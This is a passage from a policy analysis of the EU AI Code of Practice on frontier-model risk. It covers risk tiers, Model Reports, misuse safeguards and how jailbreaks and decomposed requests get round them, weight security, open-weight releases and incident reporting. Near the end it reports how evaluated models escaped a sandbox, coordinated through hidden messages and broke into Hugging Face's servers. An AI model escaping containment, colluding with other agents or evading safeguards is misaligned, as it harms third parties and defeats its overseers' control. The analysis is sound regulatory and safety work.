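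The margin was useful here, because the first suspicion proved correct and the precautions started more than three weeks before it was confirmed. But reaching the highest tier did not stop the release. Under the Code, too, a company can release a high-tier model if the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. That decision depends on how well the safeguards work, and the company that wants to sell the model is the first to judge this.

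Astra also left OpenAI without a higher cyber tier, because a model that meets the "Critical" definition has reached the top of its three tiers. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI needs a fourth. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework.

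If a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires it to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards or security measures, and then repeat the whole assessment before going any further. The duty covers development and internal use as well as sale, so a company cannot satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff while it continues training.

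The signatory must also judge the overall risk. Several risks that are each just below their limits could together be too high, but a company that expresses one risk as a tier and another as a word has no obvious way to add them up.

### The Model Report

The signatory sets out its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office. The central part justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The signatory must also describe the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. In the worked example, a good condition would be that the safeguards stop less than 62% of the added harm, because the signatory and the AI Office could both check for that later.

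The report also covers:

- how the company made its decision, and whether outside evaluators or governments influenced it;
- the risk scenarios, the estimates and the test results;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the model's full ability;
- the safeguards and their known limitations;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

Samwald and colleagues set the deadline for the report at the moment the model reaches the market. The report is not an application for permission, since the AI Office may first see it on the day of release. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies the justification without delay.

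A signatory normally has to provide an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. One exception is when the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use have not changed. OpenAI's version of this exception is slightly looser, since it will skip the update if capabilities have not *materially* changed. Signatories also publish a summary where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, leaving out commercially sensitive details and information that would weaken the safeguards.

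OpenAI wants to go further and adopt "safety cases", structured, evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning can continue. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. Still, a report before training resumes would come when a developer has less to lose by stopping than on the day of release.

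### Who decides inside the company

The Code tries to keep the people who profit from a release from being the only ones who judge its risk. A signatory is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if it follows this arrangement, as appropriate to the risks:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
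| Managing the risks | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Checking that the system works | An internal audit function or equivalent, with outside help |

Smaller companies can assign the oversight to a single board member. All signatories must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff feeling able to challenge decisions and companies not retaliating against anyone who reports a danger to the authorities.

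At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, and assesses the remaining risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, and the leadership decides.

OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, is the responsible provider for the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk. This gives the AI Office a company within the Union to deal with. But OpenAI's public framework does not explicitly give the Irish board the power to stop a release that OpenAI's leadership has approved. The board may also find it hard to contradict the parent company, which develops the model and probably holds most of the technical knowledge.

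### Do providers set their own limits?

Each signatory to the Code writes its own risk tiers, chooses its safety margin and decides whether its model passes. The Code sets no maximum for expected deaths or euros of damage. Critics can fairly compare this to letting a chemical plant choose its own pollution limit. Anterola and colleagues found that companies had set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". They fear a race to the bottom, in which a company with strict thresholds loses business to one with looser thresholds and then relaxes its own.

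Companies have also changed their limits as their models approached them. Anthropic, for example, reworded CB-2 in 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a change makes a limit clearer or just more convenient for the company.

Signatories must justify their limits to the AI Office by explaining how their tiers and margins keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The Office can question the explanation. This requirement already prevents a signatory from leaving cyber offence without a tier, letting a model exceed the highest tier it has defined, or releasing a model while admitting that the risk is unacceptable.

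A single legal limit would also have problems. If experts' and a language model's estimates for the same ransomware scenario can differ more than tenfold, companies could meet almost any limit by choosing favourable inputs. For biological weapons, no defensible number exists yet. If providers set the limits, they can also revise their tiers much faster than legislators could amend a law.

But requiring signatories to give reasons does not set a limit on acceptable risk. If one signatory accepts €100 million of added loss and another accepts €1 billion, both could write a coherent justification, and the Code contains no figure that the AI Office could use to reject the second. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar pattern internationally, in which governments have mostly enforced transparency about cyber and CBRN misuse and seldom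 prescribed specific technical measures.

Anterola and colleagues propose a compromise: all companies would share a minimum threshold and a common way of measuring it, but any company could be stricter. This looks feasible for cyberattacks, because OpenAI's middle tier and Google's threshold already describe roughly the same harm. The AI Office's contractors are developing thresholds for each of the specified risks, and these could serve as the minimum. Until the Office adopts a minimum, the main constraint on a provider with a lenient threshold is the Office's willingness to press it for a better justification.

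## Which safeguards reduce misuse, and how well do they work?

In the worked example of a ransomware gang, the provider could release its model only if safeguards removed about 62% of the harm the model would add. Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning that they work against people trying to defeat them. The measure gives examples but makes none compulsory. Four matter most for cyberattacks and biological weapons: filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers, and limiting who can use the model.

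All four safeguards also hinder legitimate users, because a security engineer or virologist needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker. The Code's recitals encourage methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledge that such targeted methods take more work.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This is appealing because no prompt can extract information that the model lacks.

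*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for biology. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text on dual-use biology from the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological threats, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning this knowledge when trained further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that the filter had removed. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

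Filtering has been less effective for hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download its parameters (weights) by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It kept general coding material.

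Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without these cuts, using a test that required both models to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reported the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
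| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still gained nearly 48 percentage points over its predecessor, compared with the 57 it would have gained without filtering, so it kept about five sixths of the improvement in hacking. This is probably because finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding the program, which a good coding model learns to do.

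Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It succeeded on its own test, where the filtered model scored below DeepSeek's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result in December. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes three new simulated networks with stronger security, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not extend the absolute frontier, since better closed models exist, but it did extend the cyber capability available in models that anyone can download.

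Filtering makes Kimi K3.1 Pro somewhat less useful to defenders, such as companies that use it to check their own software. Ordinary programmers seem to have lost little, since Moonshot reports that the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. They reward the model for refusing many such requests and for helping with similar but harmless ones. The model still contains the dangerous knowledge but learns when to withhold it.

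Refusal training makes a large difference when developers take it seriously. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused consistently. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, gave a slightly more favourable assessment, calling GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed", but it also found that they allowed help with developing exploits.

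Z.ai did more to prevent misuse of its next version, GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. These safeguards don't seem to have been enough. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

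Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The finding on GLM-5.3 is still plausible, given what SaferAI and CAISI found in its predecessor. The finding on Claude is weaker evidence, because a company has usually already defended its own models against the simple techniques it knows about, and a skilled attacker would try others.

Refusal training can fail when a harmful request looks harmless. The state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 posed as security testers and split the attack into innocent-looking pieces. A model that refused every such piece would be useless to real security testers, who ask for the same things. A model usually cannot verify who is asking, so developers have to choose between refusing too much and refusing too little.

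### Screening requests and answers

A provider can add a classifier, a separate program (usually another AI model) that reads the conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. An attacker then has to get past both the original model and the classifier, which is built only to spot misuse.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested this approach at Anthropic, mainly against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, had a model generate thousands of examples of each, and trained the classifiers on these examples. In an automated test of 10,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model took about 24% more computing power.

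People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards for nearly any question. But that version blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic later invited the public to attack an improved version, a participant found a universal jailbreak.

A classifier that blocks 95.6% of attempts can still let a persistent attacker through, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had, hypothetically, a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider can reduce this risk by closing accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier, so screening works much better when combined with monitoring of use. Getting one answer past a classifier is also easier than getting through the hundreds that a long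 biological project would need.

Anthropic now uses classifiers on Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. According to longform.social, they screen for offensive hacking, advanced biological research and chemical risks, and pass suspicious requests to an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8. External testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Anthropic also invites security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through a public programme.

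Passing a request to an older model is less disruptive than refusing it. Fable 5 passes requests on less than 5% of the time, but this affects some users far more than others. Someone planning a holiday will never notice the classifiers, while a virologist may trigger them many times a day and lose access to the new model for the work that needs it. Cybersecurity is harder still, because Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code for flaws, and such a request can look the same whether the code belongs to the user or to a future victim.

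### Staged release and trusted access

If a provider cannot tell from a request whether the user is honest, it can check the user instead. Measure 5.1 gives two examples, limiting access to vetted users and widening access gradually as evidence comes in. Proposals for managed access to biological AI models are based on the same idea.

The main test of this approach so far is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that the model could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help, and decided against a general release. Instead, it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, again to vetted users, and Fable 5 to everyone else.

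The restrictions may also have kept attackers out, since Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models. That could be partly because the models had few users, and the company can only count misuse it detects.

The 10,000 vulnerabilities are good evidence that the defenders benefited, but a vulnerability that someone has found is not necessarily one that someone has repaired. The benefits also reach some organisations much earlier than others:

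- The selected defenders benefit first, because they can examine their own systems with the model.
- Everyone who uses the same software benefits next, when the repairs arrive. A small clinic in Portugal gains from a safer operating system without ever hearing of Glasswing.
- Organisations with unusual or custom-built software may not benefit at all. Nobody with access has a reason to look at the control program that one water company commissioned fifteen years ago.

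European public bodies have also been at a disadvantage, since the EU had to negotiate for access to Mythos. Some delay is unavoidable, because vetting takes time and each additional user adds an account that criminals could steal.

Z.ai used its rivals' access restrictions as a selling point for GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Z.ai itself withheld the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, with no end date. Two weeks might be enough to discover a serious problem, but it is far too short for defenders to fix thousands of flaws.

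### Testing the safeguards themselves

Under Appendix 3.3 of the Code, signatories must test how well their safeguards work, and the testing must be more thorough the more a release decision depends on those safeguards. They have to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

The Code does not specify how to report the results. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposed seven recommendations for how to do it. The first two would make results comparable across companies. Providers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each category of biological risk, together with the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. Both figures are necessary because a filter could stop all misuse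 by blocking every question about biology, but it would then be useless for legitimate work. Providers would also report how easily testers got past the safeguards and how capable the model was once they had, because some ways of defeating safeguards also make the model's answers worse and therefore less useful to an attacker.

The third recommendation is to assess safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model. Suppose a company offers one model in three settings: a public app with strict screening, an interface for business customers with lighter screening, and a trusted access programme with the biology filters off. If the screening blocks 98% of dangerous requests in the app, that figure doesn't measure protection in the other two settings, and an attacker will choose the setting that is easiest to get into. The trusted access programme may still be the safest of the three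 if the company checks its users carefully, but testers would have to examine those checks to find out.

GovAI also wants safeguards to become stronger as a model improves within a risk tier. If safeguards change only when a model crosses a threshold, the remaining risk can grow steadily between thresholds. For example, Anthropic applies the safeguards for its novice threshold, CB-1, to Mythos 5.1, which is probably much more capable than the first models to receive them. Under GovAI's proposal, providers would also explain how they reassess their safeguards when someone discovers a new weakness.

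To protect legitimate research, the final two recommendations are that providers set up trusted access programmes for scientists and add other forms of oversight to compensate. GovAI also sketches how these results could be combined into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker. This proposal is preliminary because most current tests cover only the model's own behaviour, not access checks or monitoring after release. The seven recommendations are more useful for now, and a signatory could adopt them in its next Model Report without waiting for the AI Office.

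### Protecting the model from theft

None of these safeguards helps much if someone steals the model's parameters. Commitment 6 therefore requires signatories to protect the parameters until they publish or securely delete them.

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security must withstand. These must include insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, and outside groups that do not work for a state. Samwald and colleagues define the outside group as having roughly the capability of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.

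The Code lists the measures it expects, and a signatory may replace one only with something that achieves the same objective. Signatories should, among other things,

- keep a register of every device and location that holds the parameters, and encrypt them in storage and in transit;
- authorise each person and program that can reach the parameters, and review the list at least every six months;
- check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who might get access;
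- isolate models while they run, so that a model cannot copy itself out; and
- test the defences with simulated attacks, and keep a team ready to respond to alarms.

€1 million is little compared with the cost of training such a model, though it buys more every year. Judging by how cheaply GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy, ten professionals with a strong AI model could now attempt far more than ten could when the Code's drafters chose the figure in 2025.

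More seriously, the Code does not name intelligence services, which can spend far more than €1 million. Signatories do have to include "other expected threat actors", based on what their models can do now and are likely to do soon. A company whose model can break into well-protected networks should expect states to want it. But each company decides for itself which actors to expect, and defending against a major intelligence service is very expensive.

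Commitment 6 exempts models that are less capable than one anyone can download. This is sound when the exempt model is worse in every respect. But the Code does not explain whether to compare models overall or for each risk, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a closed model that is worse at most things but better at hacking. Such a model is quite possible now that developers such as Moonshot deliberately weaken their open models' hacking abilities. Only comparing models for each risk fits the purpose of the commitment, because a thief would steal the closed model for the abilities the open one lacks.

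### What survives when anyone can download a model

An open-weight release lets anyone download model weights that they would otherwise have to steal. The developer can still choose what the model learns in training, but it loses control of nearly everything else.

| Safeguard | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Survives, although users can supply the missing information or try to train it back in |
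| Training the model to refuse | Comes with the model, but further training can remove it |
| Screening requests and answers | Works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it |
| Trusted access | Ends, since nobody has to apply |
| Closing the accounts of attackers | Ends, since users need no account with the developer |

Measure 5.1 requires signatories to take their release strategy into account, and it lists further training by an attacker among the attacks safeguards must withstand. A signatory that publishes its model's weights therefore cannot base its case on refusals and screening, even if these work well on its own website. It has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the ability would add little to what people already have.

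If a provider discovers a problem in a model it hosts, it can add a filter the same day or switch the model off. After an open-weight release, it can remove the files from its own website but cannot delete the copies that other people have made. Measure 4.2 lists recalling a model among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but recalling an open-weight model would achieve very little. The safety margin set before release therefore has to cover everything that users might later do with the model, including combining it with tools that do not exist yet.

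A model's size provides some protection against misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, so an attacker needs expensive hardware or a hosting company that does not vet its customers. But GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion, and the NCSC found in November 2026 that attackers were already using cheap open models.

### How long does a restriction last?

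A restriction on a closed model is useful only until a comparable model becomes available without the restriction. Several groups have tried to measure this delay. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a combined index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

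| Source | Ability measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The UK figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the general figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They do not show open models steadily catching up, since AISI's estimate of the cyber gap shrank while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly, and in December AISI judged that the cyber gap had "broadly held". The two groups use different tests, so a difference of a month or two between their estimates means little.

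When closed models improve quickly, a model six months behind them can also be much less capable and fail at tasks they complete. TechInformed reported a joint British and American test in which models attacked a simulated network. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5.

Still, Epoch AI's estimate implies that keeping a dangerous hacking ability behind safeguards delays public access to it by about half a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, in September 2026. If the lag stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking skills by about March or April 2027. This date is extrapolated from a few models, and developers could lengthen the lag by filtering more aggressively or holding models back. But a European hospital deciding when to replace its old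 systems would be unwise to count on a longer lag.

Restricted access helps defenders who use the time it gives them, and half a year is long enough to find and repair a great many flaws, as Glasswing showed. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already made the dispute over restricted access pointless, but this goes too far.

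Security fixes can reach users too slowly to protect them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the delay between when Firefox's developers publish a fix in the browser's code and when users receive it. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the underlying flaws and built working exploits for six recent releases, at a computing cost of around $1,000 each. Users were still exposed even though the defenders had already found and fixed the flaws. Software makers could close much of this gap by delivering fixes as soon as they publish them.

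A lag of half a year helps defenders much less against biological weapons than against hacking, because vaccines, disease surveillance and compulsory DNA screening take years to put in place and cannot be sent out like a software update. The lag may be no longer for biology than for hacking, since SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models on biological tasks as well. Filtering the training data therefore matters most for biology, because it is the only one of the four safeguards that users of an open-weight model cannot simply switch off. Filtering also seems to work better for biology than for hacking.

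### The case for openness

Open-weight models have large benefits, including for security. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so patients' data and the details of its network never leave the building. It can adapt the model to its own equipment and keep it if a foreign company or government later withdraws access, which matters to Europeans who depend on American providers. AISI, which has documented the risks in detail, also lists private hosting, open collaboration and several kinds of AI safety research among the advantages. O'Brien and colleagues could test whether filtering withstands further training only because they had full access to their models' parameters.

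Moonshot argues that with open models, many more organisations can check their own code for flaws and fix them, even in old programs that are otherwise neglected. This is a good answer to the weakness of programmes like Glasswing, which are limited to selected partners. The water company with the fifteen-year-old control program will probably never be selected, but it could pay a local security firm to examine the program with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

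The strength of this argument depends on the risk. In cybersecurity, millions of organisations have systems to defend, and defenders need roughly the same skills as attackers. In biology, few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous knowledge, and most of them work at institutions that a provider can check. It is therefore reasonable to accept more openness for hacking skills than for knowledge of pathogens. A developer can do this within a single model by filtering the two kinds of data differently.

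Defenders of openness also point out that a new open model adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable one. This is true and fits the Act's focus on what a particular model adds. But the first open model to reach a new level of capability does add risk, and its developer may not know it is the first. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a rival before publishing the weights and concluded that its own model was behind. AISI's contrary result came a month after the weights were public.

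## What must providers watch for and report after release?

Before release, a provider can only forecast how people will use its model and how well the safeguards will work. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to keep checking these forecasts once the model is on the market, so they can tell whether a risk is no longer acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Commitment 9 also requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, with deadlines as short as two days.

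### Watching how people use a model

Samwald and colleagues list eleven examples of monitoring methods, which signatories must take into account without having to use them all. The most relevant to cyberattacks and biological weapons are:

- analysing records of the model's inputs and outputs, using techniques that protect users' privacy;
- collecting reports from users and third parties through feedback forms, anonymous channels and bug bounties (rewards for people who find weaknesses);
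- searching known malware, software repositories, public forums and social media for patterns of use; and
- recording breaches of the model's terms of use and any incidents that follow.

A provider's records can reveal misuse early, but they cover only its own service. If an attacker writes malware with a model in March and uses it in June, the provider may see nothing in June unless someone traces the malware to the model. The developer of an open-weight model has no records of what people do with it on their own computers, so it depends heavily on malware collections, forums and reports from others. A signatory that sells a chatbot or other product built on its own model must also monitor the model in that product.

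Some misuse shows up in how people use a model. In its September 2026 threat report, for example, Anthropic described a group that had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock. Many of the individual requests could have come from an honest security researcher, but the pattern as a whole was much harder to explain innocently. Anthropic disrupted the operation, though the group could presumably keep the exploits it had already built and continue with another company's model.

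Under the Code, a provider that closes accounts must also consider whether the case changes its risk estimate. For example, a provider that had expected a small group to find two or three flaws a month would need to raise that figure after this group found more.

### Access for outside researchers

Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can then look for dangerous abilities that the company missed, even after its own team has moved on to the next model. This check is weakened because the company selects the evaluators. It must publish its selection criteria, but the Code doesn't define an adequate number.

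The Code also prohibits legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators, such as suing them or cutting off their access because of what they found. To keep this protection, they must not intentionally

- disrupt the service without permission;
- use confidential user data in violation of EU law; or
- endanger public safety and security.

Evaluators also must not use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses. That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary". A way round a biological filter is an obvious case for a longer delay, because publishing it could help attackers before the company has fixed the problem. But the Code does not specify who decides what is necessary, and a company may have other reasons to want the findings kept unpublished.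 The protection also seems to cover only evaluators with this special access, so a researcher who tests the public model uninvited may still risk a lawsuit.

### When a new assessment is due

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. In the ransomware example, the provider would have to repeat the full assessment and report the results to the AI Office if monitoring showed that the safeguards removed less of the added harm than it had assumed and left more than its limit allowed.

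Measure 7.6 gives other examples of such grounds, including a material change in the model's abilities or use, a better evaluation method, and a serious incident or near miss (an event that could have become a serious incident). The incident can also involve "a similar model". If criminals used one company's model to shut down a hospital, providers of similar models might have to reconsider whether theirs could do the same.

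If a deliberate change to a model, such as giving it a new tool, calls for an update, the provider must complete the assessment and the report before releasing the change. For other updates, it has a "reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define.

Signatories must provide the six-monthly update for the most capable models even if nothing has gone wrong. They can skip it if the model is unchanged, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

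The exception for unchanged models does not mention safeguards. If attackers discover a jailbreak that works on nearly every question, the provider might argue that no six-month update is due because the model itself has not changed, even though attackers can now get far more out of it. The general duty to update should cover this case, but only if the provider notices the jailbreak and accepts that it undermines the earlier assessment.

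### The deadlines for serious incidents

Under Article 55, providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets fixed deadlines for signatories to do so. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An attack destroys control equipment at a power company |
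| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days | Criminals steal the customer records of a large software supplier |
| Death of a person | 10 days | A patient dies because ransomware has closed an emergency department |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | A laboratory worker falls seriously ill after following a model's bad advice |

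A data theft has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, probably because a cyberattack may still be spreading and a quick warning can help other organisations protect themselves.

The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be some time after the incident. The signatory must report even if the involvement is indirect or only reasonably suspected. The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the signatory is doing about it. If the signatory does not yet know something, it can say so in the report instead of waiting.

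While the incident is unresolved, the signatory sends an interim report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must analyse the incident's root cause, including how anyone got round the safeguards. Signatories keep the records for at least five years.

The Commission has published a template for these reports and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

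### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The clearest test of the five-day deadline so far involved no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating several models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking tasks, with their safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The models ran in an environment that was meant to have no direct internet access.

The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that AI agents working on separate tasks had also found a way to leave each other messages to share discoveries and divide up the work. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most already had the answers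 they needed, but wrongly believed they also had to show that they had found them in the intended way. The break-in did not improve their scores.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of the agents' messages and internet access, but the leaders who later handle the July response do not learn how significant they are |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, then rebuilds the affected software and resumes testing |
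| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed login details online and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

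Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not know which company's models were involved, so it could not have told the police.

OpenAI (2026) at first attributed the break-in to both GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. By August, it had concluded that the prototype drove most of the attack, while agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data into a public dataset. The difference between the two models turned out to be legally important.

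If the Code's deadlines applied, OpenAI had until about 25 July to submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, counting from the day it made the connection. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that the company reported the hack to the AI Office. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public. OpenAI would then have told the Commission by 21 July, well within five days. But informing officials may not amount to submitting an initial report with everything the Code requires, so the quotation does not show whether OpenAI met the deadline.

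The more serious delay came before OpenAI knew of the incident. The agents had broken into Hugging Face more than a week earlier, and a team had seen warning signs in May. The reporting deadline depends on when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report later. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to track relevant information before an incident occurs.

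### Did OpenAI have to report it?

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

The simplest argument that OpenAI had to report concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that the model was already available in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI could reply that customers could not use the version it was testing, which had reduced safeguards. But the Code's duty applies when a signatory's model is involved "directly or indirectly" in a serious incident, and it covers the model's entire lifecycle, so testing after release should count.

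A second argument would also cover the unreleased prototype. The exemption does not extend to real-world testing (MLex, 2026), and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. However, OpenAI had planned a contained test, and it is unclear whether a test becomes a real-world one when the model escapes.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, takes the opposite view, that the exemption probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also think the rules don't cover testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming this, because the Act may cover models they never release publicly. The Commission's position is closer to Andrš's, since it holds that a provider can have duties before a model reaches the market.

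Bastians and Herbosch seem to have the better argument for this incident, because a model that was already on the market took part in the attack. That was partly luck, since if the prototype had acted alone, the duty to report would have depended on the much less certain argument about real-world testing. A future incident could easily involve only a prototype, because companies test their most capable models before putting them on the market.

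The gap also matters for human misuse, because a criminal could steal an unreleased model or an employee could use one for an attack. The Code counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious cybersecurity breach, but a company could argue that the Act did not yet apply to the model. That argument remains untested because OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident. A company that wanted to keep an incident quiet would have more reason to rely on the exemption.

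### How serious is serious?

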